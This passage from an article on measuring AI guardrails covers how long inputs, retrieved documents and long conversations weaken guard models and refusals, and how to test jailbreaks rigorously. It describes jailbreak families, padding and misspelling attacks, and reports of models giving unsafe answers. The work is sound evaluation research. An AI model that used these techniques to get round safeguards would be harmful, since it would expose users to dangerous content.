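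Ordinary documents might cause even more false alarms, because Chen and colleagues had removed every passage from the filler that any of several guard models flagged as unsafe. A real report or novel would include such passages. Splitting the text can also separate a request from the part that makes it harmful.

The guard models also caught unsafe prompts more often near the beginning or end of the input than in the middle, and the gap grew from 6.7 percentage points at 250 words to 30.9 at 16,000. A test that always puts the unsafe prompt in the same place can therefore make a guard model look much better or worse than it is.

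### Retrieved documents

With RAG, even a short question can produce a long prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and counted how often five guard models changed their verdicts. When used as input filters, the models changed between 3% and 24% of their verdicts, 10.9% on average. In 72% of these changes, a correct verdict became a wrong one.

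To test output filtering, the researchers showed the guard model the same answers with and without the passages. Verdicts changed in 5% to 15% of cases, with an average of 8.4%. They checked 150 of these changes by hand and judged that 64% made the verdict worse.

A guard model that gave steady verdicts as an input filter did not always do so as an output filter, and vice versa. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdicts more often than the other four guard models when filtering inputs, but less often than the other two Llama Guard models when filtering outputs. GPT-oss-20B was the second steadiest input filter and the least steady output filter. A developer who tested guard models only on questions could therefore choose the wrong one to check answers.

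Adding one passage caused most of the changes, and going from one to ten caused few more. She and her colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause. That is reasonable if length means the total number of words, but dilution could produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, a question of 20 suspicious tokens has an average score of 0.9 by itself. Adding one harmless passage of 250 tokens lowers the average to 0.11, and adding ten lowers it only to 0.06.

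The harmless passages also changed about 14% of the input verdicts on questions that only looked harmful, but most of these changes were corrections. The passages apparently pushed the guard models towards "safe" whether or not that was right. This would make a filter block fewer innocent questions, but it would also let more harmful ones through.

It is less clear whether the subject of the added text matters. When random passages replaced the relevant ones, three guard models changed fewer of their verdicts on inputs and the other two changed more. In the *LongGuard* tests, guard models caught slightly more unsafe examples when the filler was on the same subject as the example.

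Two simple fixes helped little. Having GPT-oss-120B reason for longer lowered the share of its verdicts that changed by only about 0.5 percentage points when it filtered inputs and 1.5 when it filtered outputs. Telling the guard models to ignore retrieved documents reduced the number of changes for three of the five input filters, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

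### When the model reads the long text

Long text can also affect whether a model refuses. Kramár and colleagues cite 2024 work by Anil and colleagues in which very long prompts filled with examples weakened refusals. Ordinary documents may have an effect too. In *LongSafety* (2025), Lu, Cheng and colleagues collected 1,543 harmful requests, each with related web documents averaging 5,424 words, and sent the requests to 16 models with and without the documents.

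Every model was less safe with the documents. The share of cases handled safely fell from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o, and from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The scoring exaggerates these declines. The researchers sent each long version twice, once with the request before the documents and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. If a model had an independent 75% chance of answering safely each time, it would score 75% without documents and 56% with them, even if the documents made no difference. Some requests, such as those for a summary, also make little sense without a document.

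Their smaller experiments are more informative. They sent four models 400 of the requests with random words, an unrelated document or the original document, all of equal length. Each model was least safe with the original document. The researchers also tested length by adding the most relevant words first. GPT-4o became much less safe with the first 500 words but changed little after that, while Llama 3.1 models kept becoming less safe as more were added. Content seems to have mattered more than length for GPT-4o, and both may have mattered for the Llama models, although the text added later was also less relevant.

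Training on long examples may help. *LongSafety* (2024), a separate project with the same name, reports that after such training, open models could match or beat commercial ones on its multiple-choice tests. But five of the ten test tasks also appeared in the training data, and choosing a safe option is easier than writing a safe answer.

Padding has less predictable effects on agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 40% or less. GPT-5's stayed high.

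A lower refusal rate did not necessarily mean more harm. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so it could not carry out the harmful ones it had stopped refusing. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may not have come from its safety training, because its score on harmless tasks also fell by half. A tester who measured only refusals would have judged Grok 4 Fast more dangerous and GPT-4.1-nano safer, although both had mainly become less capable.

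### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, which can make its safeguards less reliable. In the company's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

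Salmani and Lewis measured a decline of this kind in three open models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful requests, and Llama Guard 4 classified each answer as safe or unsafe. At the start, 85% to 100% of the answers were safe, depending on the model and request. By the sixth answer, the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%.

The simulated user's messages became less openly harmful later in these conversations, but the answers kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions make further ones more likely, which is plausible given the tendency towards continuation that Wei and colleagues described. The experiment included no equally long conversation about something harmless, so it can't separate the effect of the number of messages from the effect of the pressure in them. It also used only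 two requests and one automatic judge.

Models' answers can become much less safe even in conversations too short for length to be the cause. *TAF-MED* (2026) describes 4,000 three-question conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. Models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of their first answers, 63.0% of their second and 53.1% of their third. Among the conversations that began safely, the share with an unsafe second answer ranged from 21.5% to 79.9%, depending on the kind of follow-up question.

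*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tested how models respond to children, also found that the subject matters. Answers often got worse over successive questions about self-harm, sex, health and family problems, but their quality generally stayed stable in harmless conversations. The harmless conversations are a useful control, although they gave the models fewer chances to respond unsafely.

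OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

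The two reports must describe different tests. A rate can't exceed 100%, so a 50% improvement means the earlier rate was at most 67%, well below 95%. OpenAI says it designed the later test around especially difficult cases but doesn't give the rates before and after the changes.

The company also introduced short notes that carry safety-related facts from one conversation to another. These help when the warning signs are in an earlier conversation, where a filter that reads only the current one cannot detect them.

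### Long answers

Output filters can miss a few harmful sentences in a long, mostly harmless answer. In the *LongGuard* tests, guard models caught 83.5% of unsafe answers when the unsafe part made up at least half of the text, but only 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. Models that write out their reasoning before answering increase this risk because they can produce thousands of tokens for a filter to check.

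Splitting the text also helped on two sets of long answers, raising the average F1 score for unsafe answers from 0.52 to 0.78 on one and from 0.54 to 0.76 on the other. Chen and colleagues had lengthened these answers with Wikipedia passages, so the unsafe part was probably easier to isolate than in an answer that a model wrote as a whole. Long answers can also mislead the judge in a test. Testers at Anthropic, for example, earned points simply because an answer was long.

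### Separating length from what fills it

The best comparison keeps the request the same and changes the length and the filler separately. A tester of the bookshop chatbot, which must not reveal how novels end, could ask for an ending in a short message, then add 2,000 words about gardening, then replace those with 2,000 words about the novel. If the chatbot fails equally often with both fillers but rarely with the short message, the likely cause is length or dilution. If it fails only with the text about the novel, the likely cause is the content of that text.

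Repeating the request until it fills 2,000 words would show whether a filter misses requests in long prompts because of the length or because other text dilutes the request, as it did for guard models. This test works less well for the chatbot's own refusals, because repetition can itself weaken them, as it modestly did in Buskila's study of MedGemma.

To test long conversations, the tester could compare fifty messages that keep asking for the novel's ending with fifty messages about gardening followed by one request for it. A third version, with only three or four insistent messages, would show whether pressure works without length. The tester should also ask harmless questions in each version, such as what the bookshop's opening hours are. If the chatbot can't answer those after fifty messages either, its failure to reveal the ending is weak evidence about its guardrails.

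## How to tell whether a failure is general

A tester misspells three words in a question, and the bookshop chatbot reveals how a novel ends. The misspellings may have weakened its guardrails, but there are other possible explanations, and each has its own check. In order, the tester should:

1. Repeat the same prompt, because the first success may have been luck.
2. Run a paired test, because the chatbot may answer the question without the misspellings too.
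3. Use new requests and new misspellings, because the prompt may suit only one case.
4. Try other models and later versions, because the fault may be a quirk of this one.
5. Grade the answers again, because the judge may have mistaken a harmless answer for a failure.

The quickest checks come first. Repeating one prompt 20 times takes minutes and can save the tester from writing 200 new requests to investigate a failure that happened by chance.

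### Repeating the prompt

If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each try, the probability of at least one success in K independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a chatbot has a 1% chance of failing on each try, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries. A tester who sends 100 misspelled questions and sees one failure may therefore have learned only that the chatbot occasionally fails.

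The same thing happens with undisguised requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. When they sent each request once, none of their three automatic judges found a harmful answer. When they sent each one 100 times, the judge with the lowest count found that half of the requests had drawn at least one harmful answer, and an author's informal reading put the share at about 42%. If they had tried a disguise 100 times and the plain request once, the disguise would have looked very effective even if it did nothing.

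Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this mistake in a published comparison. One jailbreak got 392 tries at each request and succeeded on 89% of requests, while its rival got one try at each and succeeded on 31%. But even a method with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

In one test, researchers sent 160 plain requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study, which gave each jailbreak about 50 tries, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they give good reason to doubt that most of those jailbreaks achieved more than repetition alone would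 have.

The success that prompted the test shouldn't count towards the failure rate, because the tester picked that prompt for having worked. Two successes in 20 fresh tries give an estimated rate of 10%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried random variations of prompts. The successful ones showed no clear pattern and often failed when repeated, so one success with a misspelling is weak evidence that misspellings work in general.

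### Comparing each request with itself

The idea of testing a program with changes that shouldn't affect its output comes from software engineering. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned it into CheckList, a general method for testing programs that process language. In a CheckList invariance test, the tester changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same, then counts how often the output changes.

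Typing "thakns" instead of "thanks" in a message to an airline shouldn't affect whether a program classifies the message as positive or negative. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed how three commercial programs classified 5.6% to 10.4% of messages. The researchers compared each result with the one for the original message, so they didn't need to know the correct answer for any message. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's changes to large language models.

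A paired test of a guardrail works in the same way, except that the direction of the change matters. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to a model, each with and without misspellings, and gets these results:

| | Answered when misspelled | Refused when misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Answered when plain | 30 | 10 |
| Refused when plain | 30 | 130 |

The model answers 40 of the plain requests (20%) and 60 of the misspelled ones (30%), a rise of 10 percentage points.

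McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain the rise. It uses only the 40 requests for which the outcome changed, 30 from refused to answered and 10 the other way:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If misspelling had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a value of 10 or more would occur in about two of every 1,000 such experiments (p ≈ 0.002). A test that ignored the pairing and compared 60 out of 200 with 40 out of 200 would give a p-value of about 0.02, which is much weaker evidence from the same answers. Neither p-value measures the size of the rise, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points.

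Some of the 40 changes may have nothing to do with spelling, since a model can answer the same prompt differently a second time. Sending the plain version twice shows how many changes to expect from chance.

Both versions need the same number of tries, the same settings and the same judge. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on the model Vicuna, one that rewrites requests and one that puts them into fiction. Rewriting initially led by 64% to 32%. When the researchers allowed both methods up to five answers per request, fiction led by 66% to 16%. They had also cut the number of separate searches rewriting could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

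The paired test also reveals requests that a model had no reason to refuse. One of the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues used was about how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded on the first try without a jailbreak. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers thought that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Plain requests can also succeed because the guardrails don't cover the topic, as with drug interactions in the MedGemma study.

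The plain version must still be a real request, unlike some of the shortened requests in Xiao and colleagues' experiment on style. A plain version of a misspelled prompt is easy to write, because the tester only has to correct the spelling.

### Why 200 answers may not be 200 pieces of evidence

A tester could also get 200 pairs of answers by sending ten requests 20 times each. If misspelling always got an answer to one of the ten and had no effect on the other nine, the results would include 20 changes from refused to answered and none the other way. McNemar's test would give a value of 20 and a p-value below 0.00001, but all 20 changes would come from one request, which may contain a word that the guardrail handles badly. The results for the other nine suggest that misspelling usually has no effect.

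Repeated answers to one request aren't independent evidence about requests in general, because they share its topic, wording and difficulty. Timm and colleagues' formula for discounting overlapping jailbreaks also works for repeated tries at each request if the correlation between their results replaces the overlap. With 20 tries at each of ten requests, the 200 answers are equivalent to 200 independent ones if the correlation is zero, about 19 if it is 0.5, and ten if it is 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar correction for groups of related questions, including translations of the same question, and warns that margins of error are likely to be too narrow without it.

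A tester who can run only 200 pairs and wants to know about requests in general should usually use a different request for each pair. Repeating a request helps to measure the failure rate on that request.

### New requests and new variants

A tester who adjusts the misspellings until they work on ten questions has fitted them to those ten. The final test therefore needs questions the tester didn't use while adjusting them.

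Testing on new requests also guards against the mistake of trying many features and reporting only the one that seems to work. At the usual 5% significance level, a useless feature has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If 20 useless features are tested, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of features tested, which gives 0.25% for 20 features. The result in the table has a p-value of about 0.2%, so it would just pass. Another remedy is to keep the 5% threshold and test every promising feature again on new requests. The chance that any of 20 features with no effect passes both rounds is about 5%.

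The tester must also vary the feature itself. Misspellings can differ in number, kind and position, and a single success rate may describe only the most successful combination. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) show how misleading such a rate can be. They tested 36 settings of a jailbreak that uses encoded text, with 100 harmful requests per setting.

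| Model | Best setting | Average of 36 settings | Requests answered under at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

They argue that researchers should publish all three figures, along with the result for each setting. They also propose a measure of how unusual the best result is:

(best success rate − average success rate) / best success rate

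The measure is zero if every setting works equally well and close to one if only a few work. For Mistral it is 0.80, because the best setting did about five times as well as the average. Reporting only the 81% would make the jailbreak look far more dependable than it was, but would also leave out the requests that were answered only under other settings.

The average depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral, 15 of the 36 settings never worked. Without them, the average would be 27.3%, and the best setting's success rate would be about three times the average instead of five times. Some of the extra successes in the last column may have come from repetition, because each request got 36 tries and the researchers didn't send the plain requests 36 times for comparison.

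A tester could choose a range of realistic misspellings in advance, then report the result for each kind, as well as the average and the best.

### Other models and later versions

This check shows how widely a finding applies and whether an old one is still true. The MLCommons team, whose benchmark is described below, couldn't always reproduce the published success rates of older jailbreaks. It gives several possible reasons, including newer models, different definitions of success and jailbreaks tuned to a particular model.

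When a new version comes out, the tester should resend the plain requests as well as the misspelled ones. Suppose the old version answered 20% of plain requests and 30% of misspelled ones, and the new version answers 5% and 15%. The failure rate for misspelled requests has halved, but misspelling still adds 10 percentage points. The developer has improved refusals in general without fixing the weakness to misspelling.

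Companies can update the models they host without telling anyone, so the tester should record the date of each test as well as the model's name. If a tester sends the plain requests in March and the misspelled ones in June, an update between the two could look like an effect of spelling.

### Grading the answers again

How answers are judged can determine whether a jailbreak appears powerful or useless. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates requests into less widely spoken languages. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge counted any answer without a known refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

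A judge's mistakes do much more damage when each request is tried many times. If a judge mistakes 1% of refusals for answers, and a request counts as answered when the judge marks any of 100 tries as an answer, then 63% of requests will appear answered even if the model refused every time.

A judge's verdicts can also be inconsistent. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested four jailbreak methods on five open models, with Llama Guard models as judges. The success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, to count a jailbreak as successful. The fall disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so random variation in the judge had caused it.

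The lower rates aren't necessarily closer to the truth. If a judge recognises a harmful answer 90% of the time, the answer has a 35% chance of getting ten harmful verdicts in a row. It's also unclear how precise the results are, because Monteuuis and colleagues describe their test set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. Their advice to publish the judge's temperature and the number of checks is sound either way.

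Setting an automatic judge's temperature to zero makes it more consistent but not more accurate, and adding more judges may not help much. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 answers. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. On some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

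Those answers were unusually hard to judge because the researchers had kept only those that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, so the result doesn't mean that automatic judges are near chance on everything a model writes. But a tester who looks only at apparent successes has a similar selection of answers.

Judge errors are most misleading when they differ between the two sides of a comparison. If a is the true share of harmful answers, then on average a judge will report

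(share of harmful answers it catches × a) + (share of harmless answers it flags × (1 − a))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful answers half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, it labels 60% of one system's answers as harmful and 46% of the other's.

Misspelling could have the same effect if it makes a model's replies odder and harder to judge. A human reviewer should therefore grade a random sample of replies to both misspelled and correctly spelled requests, without knowing which are which. The sample should include replies that the automatic judge marked safe, so that the reviewer can find harmful ones it missed.

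### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems, published a larger paired test in October 2026 (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). The team sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first plainly and then with known jailbreaks applied. The requests covered 11 kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate and privacy violations, with 24 requests for each. The results cover 11 jailbreaks, each fitting in a single message.

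The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the gap was 88.92% − 81.35%, or 7.57 percentage points.

The design includes several of the checks above. The team chose the settings for each jailbreak using about 15 requests that weren't in the final test, so it didn't tune them to the test requests. However, it picked the settings with the highest success rates, so the results describe strong versions of the jailbreaks rather than typical ones. The team also discloses that one of the eight models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped to create prompts for one jailbreak and to select settings, which may have exaggerated the gap for that model.

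The kind of jailbreak made a large difference:

| Kind of jailbreak | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Role play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% |
| Encodings, direct overrides and two kinds of perturbation | 12.0% to 14.9% |
| None (plain requests) | 11.08% |

Wrappers and schemas give the model a set structure for its answer, much like the fixed formats that can leave no obvious place to refuse. Perturbations, which change the surface of a request, are the closest of these groups to misspelling. They raised the share of unsafe answers by less than four points above the overall baseline. This is consistent with earlier tests, in which misspelling had little effect on most models' refusals. We can learn little from it about filters, which misspelling weakens more, because the benchmark probably ran these open models without any.

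The jailbreaks had the greatest effect on topics where models usually refused plain requests. For violent crime, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. The first figure is imprecise because it is equivalent to three unsafe answers out of 192, but that imprecision is too small to explain the rise. For sexual content, where models had often answered the plain requests, the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

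The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. Compared with human labels, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. The human labels are also limited, because only one person labelled most of the 859 answers. Nine people labelled the first 40 and mostly agreed.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe answers would flag at least that share of answers even from a perfectly safe model, yet the benchmark reported only 11.08% and 18.65% as unsafe. The judge must have raised false alarms less often on the full benchmark, probably because many of the answers were plain refusals, which are easy to grade. So nobody can use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

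Grading errors could therefore account for part of the average gap. Suppose that 10% of answers are truly unsafe with and without a jailbreak, and that the judge catches all of them. If it also flags 2% of the safe answers to plain requests and 10% of the safe answers under attack, the reported unsafe rates will be 11.8% and 19.0%. That 7.2-point gap is almost as large as the measured one, even though the jailbreaks had no effect. These error rates are invented. A judge that missed unsafe answers in strange formats would instead make the gap too small. The much higher rates for role play and wrappers are harder to explain this way, though their answers might also be unusually difficult to judge.

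### Models that did better under attack

Three models had a negative gap, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. They were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The MLCommons team suggests several possible reasons:

- The model couldn't understand the altered requests.
- The model recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused because of it.
- The judge failed to understand unsafe answers in an unusual form.
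- The settings used to generate the answers affected the results.

The benchmark can't distinguish between these. Testing harmless requests in the same forms would show whether a model understands them and whether it refuses everything written that way. Checking a sample of the answers the judge called safe would show whether it had missed harmful ones.

### Two opposite results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

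In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had blocked every plain request in another test, run by FAR.AI, but that three jailbreaks had succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. By the MLCommons formula, that would be a Resilience Gap of 98 to 100 points. One of the three was a public jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged.

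Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. Both rates could be correct, but they wouldn't show which treatment was better. The two tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro differ in a similar way.

The most important difference is probably how they chose and combined the jailbreaks. The MLCommons team averaged the results of 11 known jailbreaks, whose settings it had chosen using other models. FAR.AI looked for jailbreaks that would defeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro and reported three that did. An average can be low even when one jailbreak always works. If ten jailbreaks succeed 5% of the time and one succeeds every time, the average is 13.6%. If the model also answers 15% of plain requests, the gap between the two rates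 is negative.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. A model that resists most known jailbreaks but fails completely against a free public one could rank poorly on this measure even if its average resistance is high.

FAR.AI's requests were about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, while the MLCommons requests also covered subjects such as hate, defamation and sexual content. A gap can be negative only if the model gives some unsafe answers to plain requests. In FAR.AI's test the model gave none, so a jailbreak could only make the result worse or leave it unchanged.

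The testers also had different access to the model. Two of FAR.AI's jailbreaks used parts of the input other than the user's message, which the MLCommons test didn't allow. This can't explain the whole conflict, because the old public jailbreak used only the user's message. The settings may also have differed, because FAR.AI ran its test through DeepSeek's own service, while MLCommons chose its models from Together AI's catalogue. Different judges could explain part of the large gap between the results, but probably not all of it.

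The two results are compatible because DeepSeek-V4-Pro may resist most of the jailbreaks in the MLCommons set but have almost no defence against the three that FAR.AI used. Running the public jailbreak on the MLCommons requests, with the same service and judge for both versions, would test this explanation.

FAR.AI's public jailbreak passes several of the checks for a general failure. It worked on many requests that the model refused when they were asked plainly, and on a later version of the model. But Struppek and colleagues reused one fixed text and don't report results for variants of it, so their test shows that the text works but not which of its features make it work.
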